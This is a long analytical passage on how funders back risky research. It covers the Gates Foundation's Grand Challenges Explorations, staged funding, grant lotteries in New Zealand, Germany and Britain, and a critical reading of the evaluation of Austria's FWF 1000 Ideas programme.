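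Giving individual managers discretion can also work against unusual people. Warren Weaver, who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for over 20 years, advised his officers to visit scientists at home and judge their personal qualities. Nintil quotes his example of a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on oak genetics, but who did not wash and swore so violently that he had no students and no job. Weaver also told officers to fund only candidates of unquestioned excellence and to refuse anyone they hesitated over. ARPA-E's directors had similar freedom but chose more of the proposals that experts disagreed about. A funder that gives its managers discretion therefore has to decide what they should use it for.

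Once ARPA-E has made an award, it allows much less freedom than HHMI, which mostly leaves its researchers alone. ARPA-E reviews its projects every quarter and involves itself closely in the work. However, it takes more risk in choosing projects than HHMI does in choosing people. Both have a reputation for backing bold research, but they don't share a single "high-risk model" that another funder could copy.

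### Grand Challenges Explorations

HHMI, the NIH and ARPA-E mostly fund trained specialists. The Gates Foundation was more open to outsiders in its programme on health problems of poor countries, which few leading scientists were working on at the time. The programme began in 2003 with large grants, spending $460 million on about 45 research teams, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation changes strategy for global health research*. It then turned to small grants for many more people.

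The Gates Foundation launched *Grand Challenges Explorations* in 2007 and asked for two-page applications. The scheme's page invites anyone "from student to tenured professor", in any discipline and any kind of organisation. Applicants need no preliminary data. The first grant is $100,000, and successful projects can compete for a second of up to $1 million.

Steven Buchsbaum, a foundation official, reported in *Grand Challenge Grants and the Gates Model* (2014) that the foundation had made more than 800 first grants in over 50 countries by February 2014. In *Bold Ideas to Tackle Big Problems in Global Health and Development*, Buchsbaum and Neal (2016) announced 43 winners from almost 1,400 applications in the 16th round, so only about 3% succeeded. A two-page application takes little time to write, but it also attracts many applicants and gives reviewers little information for choosing among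 them.

Far fewer projects reached the second stage. The foundation announced nine follow-on grants in *Grand Challenges Explorations Phase II Grants Awarded* (2010), 12 in a 2011 announcement of the same name, 15 with the ninth round in 2012 and four with the tenth round. These 40 grants amount to about one for every 20 first grants made by early 2014, though there may have been other follow-on grants. Another 11 followed in 2016. If paid in full, 800 first grants cost $80 million and 40 follow-on grants up to $40 million, so most of the money went to first attempts.

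### When staged funding pays

Staged funding means paying for a small test before a large project. Whether it beats full funding from the start depends on how much the funder learns from the test. For example, a funder with $11 million might be choosing among many ideas that each need $1.1 million in total, and 5% of them would succeed.

- If the funder pays for ten ideas in full, it can expect 0.5 successes.
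- If it makes 60 first grants of $100,000 and five follow-on grants of $1 million, the 60 will include three good ideas on average. Should the test give each of those an even chance of a follow-on grant, the funder can expect 1.5 successes.
- If the test reveals nothing, each idea has a 5 in 60 chance of a follow-on grant, and the funder can expect only 0.25 successes.

Staged funding does better in this example as long as a good idea has more than a one in six chance of getting through to the next stage. A funder could still miss that threshold, because early results from unusual work can mislead. Only 5.33% of the publications that Explorations grantees reported in a pilot survey had come out within a year of the start of the award. A funder that decides after about a year therefore has to rely mostly on unpublished results and the grantee's own account.

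Theory gives some support to funding projects in stages. The blog Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping those that show no early promise. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of ideas. If scientists know that a funder will judge them early, those with slow ideas will propose quicker ones instead, and the funder will never see the slow ones. HHMI's lenient first review protects slow ideas. The best choice probably varies with the problem. A first grant can show within months whether a compound kills a parasite in a dish, but not whether a new theory will eventually be useful.

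### What became of the Explorations projects

No outcome study of Grand Challenges Explorations seems to exist. The Gates Foundation collected reports from grantees in its 2016–18 pilot, and they listed 194 publications, 315 collaborations, 66 influences on policy and 14 artistic works. The foundation published these figures as "fun facts" and promised a fuller report. The figures don't include the number of grantees who took part or any comparison with other grants, so they can't show whether the programme worked.

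People sometimes cite Buchsbaum (2014), *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?*, but it covers different grants, the 44 original large projects, which went to established scientists. It sorted them by whether they had led to something the foundation would develop further. Nine were on a path to development, ten had contributed tools or knowledge to other projects, and 25 had done neither. The foundation made this judgement itself, although it tried to choose projects for development regardless of where they came from.

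The scorecard does show how long such work takes. At the programme's tenth anniversary, HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'* reported that no project, large or small, had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives. Gates called himself "naive" about the time required. One of the nine promising projects infected mosquitoes with a bacterium that stops them transmitting dengue. In 2021 researchers reported that a randomised trial in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, had found 77% fewer dengue cases in the areas where they released such mosquitoes. This project, which came from a specialist with a large grant, may be the programme's greatest success, but an evaluation at ten years would have missed it.

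Other failures had little to do with the scientists. Several large projects developed vaccines that needed no refrigeration, and some did good work, but African health systems had already built their vaccine distribution around refrigerators. Buchsbaum blames the foundation for posing a challenge that covered the scientific barriers but neglected the commercial and regulatory ones. Success is harder to define for a health problem than for InnoCentive's laboratory problems, because a solution also has to work in a clinic.

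The most informative evidence on Explorations comes from a survey of rejected applicants, described by Buchsbaum. In it, 43% said that they had thought of their idea in response to the call, and only 8% had found money for it elsewhere. By contrast, 80% of people who missed out on an NIH Pioneer Award had at least partly pursued their idea. The Gates Foundation therefore seems much more likely than the NIH to have paid for work that would not otherwise have happened. That is what a funder of neglected problems wants, but it is not evidence that the work was good, since other funders may have turned the ideas down for good reasons.

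The published figures also don't show how many winners came from outside global health, or how they did. The Gates Foundation often tells the story of an Argentine car mechanic who invented a device to help with difficult births. He is an outsider, but HeraldNet describes the device as backed by the US Agency for International Development, which ran its own version of Grand Challenges, so it may not be a result of the Explorations grants. Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate who had served on the original programme's board, answered "We don't know" when he asked at the anniversary meeting whether it had been a success.

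### Shared features and missing measurements

The four programmes have less in common than their reputation suggests. The Pioneer Award and Explorations both stopped requiring preliminary data, which helps people new to a topic, who have had no money to collect any. At HHMI, the Pioneer Award and ARPA-E, someone can question or interview applicants, or at least weigh the reviewers' comments, before deciding. HHMI tolerates early failure, whereas Explorations ends funding for projects that fail early and ARPA-E checks for failure every three months.

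Because each programme changed several things at once, nobody knows which features mattered. None of these funders tested this by giving similar scientists the same amount of money for either three or seven years, or by keeping the length the same and varying the conditions. The HHMI and Pioneer studies also measured success mainly by citations and expert opinion, which leaves open whether the extra papers led to treatments or tools that people use.

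Many similar programmes have had even less scrutiny. Nintil mentions Canada's Foundation Grants, which provided seven years of support and took up about a sixth of the national health research budget. The government's funding agency closed them because of inequities between groups of applicants, and apparently nobody had studied whether they produced better science. Britain's Wellcome Trust moved much of its money from projects to people, and little is known about the results there either.

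Better evidence need not be expensive. The Pioneer panel had to turn away finalists it considered excellent, and the evaluators later struggled to decide whether these people could fairly be compared with the winners. If the NIH had drawn lots among the finalists it found hardest to separate, the losers would have been a fair comparison group.

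## Grant lotteries in New Zealand, Germany and Britain

Some funders draw lots, though seldom to create a fair comparison group. Their main motive is fairness, according to earlier research described in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023). Reviewers can't reliably choose between the last few good proposals, and a draw at least treats them equally.

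### Where chance comes in

Most funders that use a lottery hold it after review and give every fundable proposal the same chance. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy do this, and Austria's national research fund also draws among proposals that a jury has judged fundable, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*. At Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, a jury chose its favourites, and the foundation then drew the same number by lot from all the fundable proposals. Another German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, draws lots among short outlines first, and only the winners write a full proposal for review.

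Each lottery design discards some information that reviewers could provide. The NIH evidence suggests that reviewers can screen out weak proposals and recognise a few exceptional ones, but have trouble ranking the many strong ones in between. A draw among all proposals above a threshold keeps the screening but gives exceptional proposals no better chance than the others. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) formalises the objection that such a draw can fund one proposal and reject another that is clearly better. Letting a jury pick its favourites before the draw avoids most of this problem. Holding the draw before review makes it worse, since reviewers never see the proposals that lose.

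### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began its lottery in 2013, the first major government funder to do so. It uses the lottery only for Explorer Grants, which take up about 2% of its spending. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, describe the process. Applicants write six pages, and panels of three researchers read them without the applicants' names. Each panel member answers yes or no to two questions:

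- Is the idea potentially transformative? It should be able to change the field radically, probably be untested, and not be the next step in existing research.
- Is it viable? The methods and research environment should be suitable, and the team should be able to make enough progress within the grant.

A proposal with at least two favourable votes is fundable. Staff then give each fundable proposal a random number in a spreadsheet and fund proposals in the order of those numbers until the money runs out. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years.

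Between 2013 and 2019 the panels passed 86 of 394 applications, and 56 of those won grants. Reviewers therefore eliminated far more applications than the draw did. In 2016 and 2018 the council funded every proposal that passed, so the draw had no effect.

Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used the scheme as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. They divided the winners' publication rate by the non-winners' rate, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the grant made no difference. The estimated ratio was 0.95 for publications (95% credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and 1.06 for citations (0.79 to 1.43). If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio.

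The trial makes it unlikely that a grant reduced publications by more than a third or raised them by more than 39%. For citations, the limits are a fall of 21% and a rise of 43%. Effects between these limits remain plausible, including some that would matter a great deal to a funder. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, an analysis of another New Zealand scheme, the Marsden Fund, linked funding to 6–15% more publications and 22–26% more papers when weighted by citations. Both ranges fall within the trial's intervals. The 39% rise in publications that Azoulay and colleagues attributed to an HHMI appointment, which was worth many times more than the trial's grants, is right at the upper limit.

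In *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* (2016), Casadevall and Fang wrote that they strongly suspected going without funding would reduce researchers' output, and that they looked forward to the results of New Zealand's trial. Philip Clarke, who worked on the trial, told HERC, an Oxford centre for health economics, that the results were inconclusive but that the study had proved such trials possible.

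A real benefit might not show up for several reasons. The grants were small, and unsuccessful applicants could reapply or find money elsewhere. The ideas were supposed to be unusual, and Wang and colleagues found that the citation advantage of highly novel papers appears only from the fourth year. Publications may also be the wrong measure. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants, found no significant difference in publications or citations, but the winners later attracted more research income.

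The New Zealand trial compares funded with unfunded researchers, so it cannot show whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel. Even if the winners had published twice as much as the losers, researchers chosen by a panel might have done better still.

### A jury and a lottery drum

The Volkswagen Foundation came closer to that second comparison. Its "Experiment!" scheme offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering, and funded 183 projects from more than 5,000 applications between 2013 and 2021. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, describes the draw the foundation added in 2017. Staff shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymous proposals in each round, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put all the fundable proposals, including the jury's choices, into a drum and drew the same number as the jury had chosen.

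In the first such round, the Volkswagen Foundation received 594 applications and shortlisted 119. The jury approved 17, and 85 projects entered the lottery, including those 17. The drawn projects were therefore a random sample of everything the jury thought fundable. A draw of 17 from 85 would include three or four of the jury's choices on average, and this overlap makes the jury-selected and drawn groups slightly more alike.

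Ulrike Bischler, who supervised the scheme, told Knoke that 60% of projects in each group had produced publications, and that the groups did not differ in articles or patent applications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, which reports a talk Bischler gave to other funders, adds that the effects on careers and later funding were also very similar.

This is some of the best evidence that a jury adds little once it has removed the unfundable proposals, but it is still weak because there were few projects. With 60 in each group, for example, equal shares of 60% would be compatible with a true gap of roughly 18 percentage points in either direction. The measure is also a poor guide to breakthroughs, because a project that led to one minor article counts the same as one that changed its field. The jury could have picked all the most important projects and the two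 shares could still be equal.

The draw changed who won. Women led one in six successful proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. The jury did not know applicants' names, so it can't simply have marked women down. Knoke attributes the change to the draw helping early-career researchers, a larger share of whom are women. An anonymous proposal can still reveal experience, for instance in how confidently it describes a method.

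### Drawing lots before review

The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education used its lottery in Freiraum, a scheme for new ideas in university teaching. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) covers three years of the scheme. In 2024 the foundation had €50 million to spend and received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters (about 250 words). It checked them for eligibility, drew 500 by lot, and asked those applicants for full proposals. Two academics and a student reviewed each of the 461 proposals submitted, and 152 won funding.

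Women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022, before the lottery, and about 45% in each of the next two years. Their share of the awards rose from 38.0% to 46.6% and then 47.4%. Luebber and colleagues suggest that applying with a short outline is less risky for people with insecure jobs or little spare time.

The 2022 round differed from ordinary peer review, which makes the comparison less useful. The foundation had accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive, which favours people who can set aside other work to write. It also changed the reviewers, from one academic and a student to two academics and a student. The increase in women's share of awards is uncertain too. The 90% confidence interval for the 2024 increase runs from 0.8 to 17.8 percentage points, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect change in only one direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, neither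 year's increase in awards would be significant at the 5% level.

The savings are probably more robust. Luebber and colleagues asked applicants how long they and their collaborators had worked on their applications. An outline took about 11 hours on average and a full proposal about 72. Valuing this time at €40 an hour, the researchers estimated that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million, including reviewing and administration. They estimated that a conventional round would have cost €13.13 million, more than a quarter of the money available, so the lottery reduced the cost by 68%.

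That estimate depends on what people said they would have done without a lottery, and only 82 applicants answered the survey about full proposals. Luebber and colleagues also compared the lottery with a system in which everyone writes a full proposal. Many funders already ask for a short outline and have reviewers choose among them, which would save much of the same time. The lottery also involved some waste, and based on the reported hours, writing outlines accounts for around 60% of its cost.

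A funder seeking breakthroughs risks losing exceptional proposals in a draw held before review. If ten of the 5,792 eligible outlines in 2024 were exceptional, a draw with 500 places would send fewer than one of them to reviewers on average, and there would be a 40% chance that it sent none. Luebber and colleagues could not measure the quality of the proposals because they were not allowed to read them, but the surveyed reviewers said it was about as high as they had expected.

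A lottery may suit small teaching grants, where many projects are worth funding and none needs to be extraordinary, but it is a poor choice if most of a scheme's value will come from one or two projects.

### More applicants at the British Academy

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its Small Research Grants in 2022. Its Fellows decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and grants are then awarded among those at random. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. About 60% pass the threshold, compared with 22% in New Zealand, so chance plays a much larger part in who gets funded.

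Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...*, checked whether the lottery caused the rise by comparing the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes, which should have been subject to the same general trends. The lottery scheme gained about 500 more applicants a year. Applicant numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers.

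The Academy's own figures help to show how the winners became more diverse:

| Group | Applications before | Awards before | Applications after | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

In both groups, the share of awards rose by about as much as the share of applications. The lottery therefore seems to have worked mainly by attracting different applicants, and hardly narrowed the gap between the two shares. A fair draw can't favour anyone, so if the remaining gap is more than chance or rounding, it must arise when the Fellows decide which applications meet the threshold.

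More than 40 independent researchers were among the award holders by January 2025. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund people without a university post, though independent researchers are not necessarily outsiders. There is no figure for how many of them applied, or how many won before 2022. The closest comparison combines them with everyone at institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, and the combined group's share of awards rose only from 85% to 87%.

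The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and it does not yet know what research they will produce.

### Objections and replies

Bram Nauta, an electronics researcher, objects in *Lottery proposals* (2026) that funders who draw lots are refusing to do their job. He resigned from a committee that hid applicants' identities and forbade members to look them up. He argues that without that information, a reviewer can't tell whether someone has tried the idea before or whether the applicant can be trusted to carry it out. Critics at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022 also warned that funding would become arbitrary if scientific quality did not decide it.

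Nauta's complaint is partly about anonymity, which a funder can use with or without a lottery. Anonymity helps newcomers because it hides their lack of a track record, though a track record may also be the best evidence that an odd project will succeed. On quality, supporters of lotteries reply that experts can't reliably rank all the proposals they must choose between. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) cites Australian data in which 9% of proposals would always win funding, 61% never would, and 29% would win or lose depending on the reviewers. Figures like these suggest funding the 9% outright and drawing lots among the 29%. Ten of the New Zealand applicants proposed something similar.

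Barnett also tells the story of Katalin Karikó, a pioneer of messenger RNA medicines. Karikó once applied to a scheme with seven applicants and money for six, and was the only one rejected. A lottery would have given her a six in seven chance of funding. But this is another example drawn from scientists who succeeded anyway.

A more practical worry is that lotteries weaken the incentive to write a good proposal. Once a proposal is above the threshold, improving it doesn't raise its odds, but submitting a second one gives the applicant another chance in the draw. Nauta says he might as well have AI write proposals in bulk. A survey by Liu and colleagues gives some reassurance, since 75% of New Zealand applicants said the lottery had not changed the time they spent and only 16% said they had spent less. However, New Zealand's panels rejected most proposals, so applicants still had good reason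 to write carefully. They would have less reason under a scheme that passes 60% of proposals.

The same survey weakens one of the main arguments for lotteries, that they save applicants time. If the British Academy's applications rise by 70%, applicants save time overall only if each application takes more than 41% less time. With a fixed number of awards, the average applicant's chance of success also falls by 41%. Limiting the number of applications per person would discourage bulk entries, and the Freiraum scheme already excludes near-identical outlines from the same group.

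Public trust may be the biggest obstacle. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, wrote that agency staff and politicians found lotteries unpalatable, and that a former head of Australia's main medical research funder had derided them. Casadevall and Fang replied that agencies do not want to admit how poorly peer review separates applications. Their paper *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) had proposed a lottery among the best proposals, largely to reduce bias. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) defends lotteries on the ground that luck has always played a part in choosing among proposals above a quality threshold.

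Researchers who have experienced a lottery are fairly tolerant of it. In New Zealand, 63% of respondents accepted it for Explorer Grants, but only 40% for other kinds of grant. The lottery had the approval of 78% of winners, compared with 44% of those the panel had rejected. Freiraum's applicants split almost evenly between the lottery and conventional review, and only a quarter expected the lottery to fund better projects. The Volkswagen Foundation received no complaints from applicants, and its grantees were enthusiastic, but they had all won. None of these surveys included taxpayers. A lottery is also easier to defend for a small exploratory scheme than for a national research budget.

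### Why nobody has tested lotteries for breakthroughs

The obvious way to settle the argument is to assign fundable proposals at random to either a lottery or a committee, and see which set of winners does better. Stafford and colleagues worked out what this would take for a large British programme that funds medical trials. They assumed that the lottery would improve the average benefit to patients by 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect to hope for. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of funded projects needed in each group is

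n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.4² ≈ 132

If one application in five succeeds, funding 132 projects in each group requires 660 applications per group, or 1,320 altogether. A funder that could contribute 180 suitable applications a year would need 7.3 years to make the awards. Projects then take years to finish, and their results take longer to reach patients, so the trial's outcome would be known about 17 years after it began. Stafford and colleagues think that running the trial might cost only about £1 million on top of the grants, so the main difficulties are the time it would take and the number of applications it would need.

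Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many applications, and making the awards alone would take about 29 years. Detecting a difference in breakthroughs would be harder still. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of projects that lead to one, a trial with the same power and application success rate would need about 3,100 funded projects in each group and 31,000 applications in total. The same funder would take about 170 years to make the awards. Even if the rates were 5% and 10%, it would take more than 30 years. Someone would also have to decide which results were breakthroughs, preferably without knowing how the funder had chosen the projects.

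Stafford and colleagues therefore recommend that funders run trials together. Twenty agencies of that size could make all the awards needed for the 5% and 10% case in under two years, but they would have to agree on a threshold and a measure of success.

A funder can answer some questions about lotteries without running a trial. In what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, the committee decides as usual and the funder calculates what a lottery would have done. If 40 of 100 fundable proposals come from women and the committee funds ten, a lottery would fund four women on average, and the funder can compare that with the committee's choices. This works for anything already known about the applicants, such as gender, career stage or distance from the field. It can't show whether the unfunded projects would have led to discoveries, because nobody carried them out with the funder's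 money.

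## Austria's 1000 Ideas programme

Austria's national research fund, the FWF, combines a lottery with a high-risk scheme called 1000 Ideas, which is meant for bold projects that ordinary reviewers might reject. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, surveyed applicants, compared their publications before and after the funding decision, and measured how widely the results varied. Few evaluations of funding schemes measure this variation, which matters a great deal to a funder hoping for rare successes. The team worked for Technopolis, a consultancy the FWF hired, and concluded that the programme is "working as intended", but several of their own tables support a more cautious conclusion.

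### How the FWF chooses projects

The FWF's *1000 Ideas* page lists grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for 6 to 24 months. From 2020 to 2025 the FWF held five calls, skipping 2023 for lack of money, and funded 107 of 1,135 applications, or 9.4%.

Applicants write seven pages without giving their names or attaching a CV. Two members of the FWF's Scientific Board score each application from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and the suitability of its approach. If the average is about 4 or higher, two members of an international jury must review it. In one recent call, 50 to 60 of about 220 applications reached this stage. If a lower-scoring application's two scores differ by more than two points, the FWF puts it in a separate group, which jury members can choose whether to review. This could rescue a proposal that divides opinion.

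The jury chooses some projects for immediate funding and declares others "worthy of funding". The Board then selects about the same number from the second group in a draw using sealed letters, and doesn't tell the winners whether the jury or the draw selected them.

Anonymity works better for the jury than for the Board, whose members belong to the Austrian research community. One reviewer, in a field with seven comparable researchers, tried to guess who two applicants were and got one right. Most jury members work outside Austria, and the jury has a rule against looking applicants up.

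### Independent researchers cannot apply

An applicant normally needs a doctorate and must hold at least a half-time job at a research institution throughout the project. The grant can't pay for that half of the job. The FWF reasons that people with a secure post can survive a failed project, and excludes doctoral students from the funding for the same reason. Among the winners who answered the survey, 82% described themselves as established or leading researchers.

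The programme therefore provides no evidence about people without a research post. It is open to researchers who are outsiders to a field, such as a physicist with an idea about biology, and hiding applicants' CVs should help them. One winner said that other funders expect an applicant who applies a new technology to a disease to be an expert in both. But Vingre and colleagues did not measure how far applicants had moved from their earlier fields, so their results can't show how these outsiders did.

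### What changed after the award

The evaluators estimated the effect of a grant using a method called difference-in-differences. If a score rises by 0.040 among funded applicants after the decision and by 0.013 among unfunded ones, the estimated effect is the difference, 0.027. Subtracting one rise from the other removes any fixed gap between the groups and any trend they share.

They first compared funded with unfunded applicants to 1000 Ideas, using 363 applications and the papers the applicants published from three years before the decision to three years after. They then compared 1000 Ideas winners with winners of the FWF's ordinary project grants, using about 500 applications in all. The table gives the estimated effects, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

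| Measure of the researcher's papers | Average | Against unfunded applicants | Against ordinary grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of fields cited | 0.54 | +0.027 (0.013) | +0.023 (0.013) |
| Citations, relative to field | 1.58 | +0.51 (0.37) | +0.60 (0.38) |
| Novelty of the text | 0.053 | −0.002 (0.002) | −0.002 (0.002) |
| Disruption index | −0.004 | +0.001 (0.001) | 0.000 (0.001) |
| Citations in patents | 0.09 | −0.08 (0.09) | −0.15 (0.08) |
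| Citations in policy documents | 0.17 | +0.21 (0.08) | +0.11 (0.06) |

Vingre and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude in their summary that the funding "causally increases the novelty of research". They call the measure in that row "novel interdisciplinarity", but it counts the fields a paper's references come from, and a paper can cite many fields in a familiar combination. Their more direct measure of novelty, which compares a paper's text with earlier work, did not rise.

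The increase in range is also small, at about a sixth of the standard deviation among researchers, and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.052. If six independent measures are tested at the usual 5% level, at least one will look significant by chance about a quarter of the time. Compared with ordinary grants, the increase is significant only at the looser 10% level. A third comparison used 1,952 applications to test whether winning made more difference in 1000 Ideas than in the ordinary scheme. The extra increase was 0.024 (0.013) in range, again significant only at the 10% level, and 0.53 (0.39) in citations.

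The citation results are too imprecise to show whether the grants helped. Compared with unfunded applicants, the interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of 1.2, which is wide given an average score of only 1.6. Only grants from 2020 to 2022 could have three years of later papers, so at most 66 funded projects contributed to the estimate. The figures also cover everything the researchers published, and a two-year grant may fund only a small part of that. Three years is too soon to judge highly novel papers, which tend to gain citations late.

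The funded and unfunded groups' ranges had followed similar trends before the decision, which makes the first comparison more credible. But the jury may have chosen people who already planned to work in more fields, which is also a problem in the study of HHMI investigators. The comparison with ordinary grants has the further problem that those grants run for four years, are usually larger and use named applications, so even a clear difference would not show which feature was responsible.

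### A wider spread, but of what?

High-risk funding is supposed to make outcomes vary more. To measure this variation, the evaluators removed each researcher's own average and their group's general trend from the citation scores, then calculated the standard deviation of what remained in the years after the funding decision.

| | Ordinary grants | 1000 Ideas | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
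| Funded applicants | 2.454 | 3.009 | 23% | below 0.001 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.521 | 2.969 | 18% | 0.30 |

The difference in spread between the schemes is almost as large among unfunded applicants (0.45) as among funded ones (0.56), so about four-fifths of it seems to come from who applies to each scheme. People with erratic citation records may be more attracted to 1000 Ideas. Vingre and colleagues instead conclude that the funding widened the spread, because the difference is statistically significant only among funded applicants.

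Within 1000 Ideas, the standard deviation of funded applicants' results was only 1% larger than that of unfunded applicants' results, yet the difference was significant (p = 0.024). A 1% gap can be significant when an 18% gap isn't, probably because the test compares average distances from the centre, which a few extreme results affect less than the standard deviation. If so, funded researchers' results were typically more scattered, but the unfunded group had a few very extreme ones. That would disappoint a funder of breakthroughs, who cares most about the extremes.

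A larger standard deviation also doesn't show that there were more great successes, because unusually poor results increase it just as unusually good ones do. Although citations can't fall below zero, these scores are relative to each person's own average, so a researcher who had one famous paper before the award can fall far below that average afterwards. The evaluation doesn't include the number of papers in the top 1% by citations or the number that nobody cited. Those two figures, for both schemes, would answer the question much better.

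Even if the 23% figure is accurate, the difference in spread is far smaller than the threefold difference in the earlier best-of-ten example. However, 1000 Ideas showed no sign of a lower average.

### Can a lottery favour novelty?

Vingre and colleagues also claim that the lottery changed which applicants won, making past citations matter less and novelty matter more. They estimated how an applicant's chance of funding changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in several measures of the applicant's earlier papers, using 686 to 792 applications depending on the measure. The changes below are in percentage points, with standard errors.

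| Earlier papers | Outside the lottery | In the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, relative to field | −0.2 (0.9) | −15.8 (6.6) |
| Range of fields cited | −2.0 (0.9) | +10.5 (5.1) |
| Novelty of the text | −2.0 (1.1) | +3.3 (8.7) |
| Disruption index | −0.4 (2.0) | +52.6 (27.6) |

Applicants' past citations had no measurable effect on who was funded outside the lottery, so the lottery had no reliance on citations to reduce. This may be because applications were anonymous and the jury couldn't see anyone's record.

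In the lottery, more-cited applicants did worse and those who cited more fields did better. A fair draw gives everyone in the pool the same chance, so these patterns are most likely due to luck in a small pool, although different odds from one call to the next could also have contributed. In their section on limitations, the evaluators warn that few applications reached the lottery and that the results are only "indicative". Their summary omits that warning, as does a later article by Anete Vingre, published by the Research on Research Institute.

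A lottery can stop reviewers from applying a bias among the proposals in the draw. Reviewers may have such a bias, since outside the lottery, applicants whose earlier papers drew on more fields were slightly less likely to win. This fits the ERC's treatment of researchers with novel records. But the Board and jury eliminate most applications before the draw, and the lottery can't correct any bias in those decisions.

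Applicants' own views of their projects don't suggest that the lottery picks bolder ideas than the jury. Of those whose projects the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who entered the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, so these differences could be due to chance.

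### How many projects failed?

The evaluation's summary gives a failure rate of around one-fifth, while Vingre's article gives around one-quarter. The survey asked winners whether they had encountered a failure, such as a major approach or hypothesis that the data did not support. Twelve said yes, 19 said no, 25 said their project was still under way, and five did not know or preferred not to say.

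The one-fifth figure is 12 divided by the 56 people who gave one of the first three answers, or 21%. No obvious calculation from the table gives one-quarter, so it is probably a loose rounding. Both figures are misleading because they count unfinished projects as if they had avoided failure. Among the 31 people who answered yes or no, the failure rate was 39%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 56%.

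A setback of this kind does not necessarily waste a project, and some winners said they changed course and found something better. Nobody asked holders of ordinary grants the same question, and their hypotheses also often turn out to be wrong, so it is unclear whether 39% is high.

The evaluators also asked grant holders whether their projects had produced valuable insights even when the original approach had not worked. All 34 who gave an opinion agreed, and another 18 said the question did not apply to them. Since only 12 had reported a failure, many of the 34 were presumably answering hypothetically. Grant holders are also unlikely to tell a funder's evaluators that their project produced no valuable insights.

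### €47.5 million of later funding

The FWF has put €16.32 million into 1000 Ideas, and project holders have reported receiving €47.5 million in later funding, according to ResearchFish, an online system for recording the results of grants. Vingre and colleagues describe this as at least three euros of further funding for every euro invested. The ratio is actually 2.9, and it doesn't show that the programme caused the later grants.

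Most winners were established scientists, who might have won other grants anyway. The evaluators did not compare winners' further funding with what similar people raised without a 1000 Ideas grant, so they could not estimate the programme's effect. The 22 entries for further funding in ResearchFish average more than €2 million each, and may include large collaborative grants only partly connected with the original project.

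Asked in the survey about money that built on the project itself, 12 winners reported a total of €6.2 million, with a median of €385,000. That total is about €0.38 for each euro invested. It is probably too low, because not every winner replied and many projects were recent, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on which money is counted.

There is better evidence that the FWF paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, though it also relies on people's own accounts. Of the winners, 56% said their project would not have gone ahead without the grant, and another 30% were unsure. Fifty-six rejected applicants had sought money elsewhere for the same or a similar idea, and 30 had succeeded. They were only 15% of those who answered the question, and may have had the most conventional ideas, but other funders were evidently willing to support some of these projects.

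### The named breakthroughs

The evaluation describes three projects under the heading of transformative breakthroughs. The most striking is about cerebral malaria, a deadly complication of malaria that affects the brain. Researchers in Innsbruck found that switching off the gene for a receptor that helps control immune cells raised the survival of infected mice from 0% to 100%. Drugs that block the receptor are already approved for other conditions.

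The grant number in the evaluation, however, belongs to an ordinary project grant. The FWF's database lists it at €479,715 for 2024 to 2028, with the aim of further preclinical validation. An earlier 1000 Ideas grant, *Defeating cerebral malaria by adenosine2a receptor blockade*, funded the same line of research. MESA, which lists malaria research projects, records that grant as €104,824 from October 2020 to June 2022. The small grant may therefore have led to the large one, as the FWF intends. That would be a good example of seed funding, but nobody has yet shown that the treatment works in people.

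The second project investigated H2A.Z, a protein that helps package DNA and control genes. The FWF lists that grant under ESPRIT, a different programme, so it is not a 1000 Ideas result unless the evaluators gave the wrong grant number. The third used AI to search satellite images for traces of vanished buildings and fields. For this project, the evaluation mostly describes what the researchers hoped to achieve.

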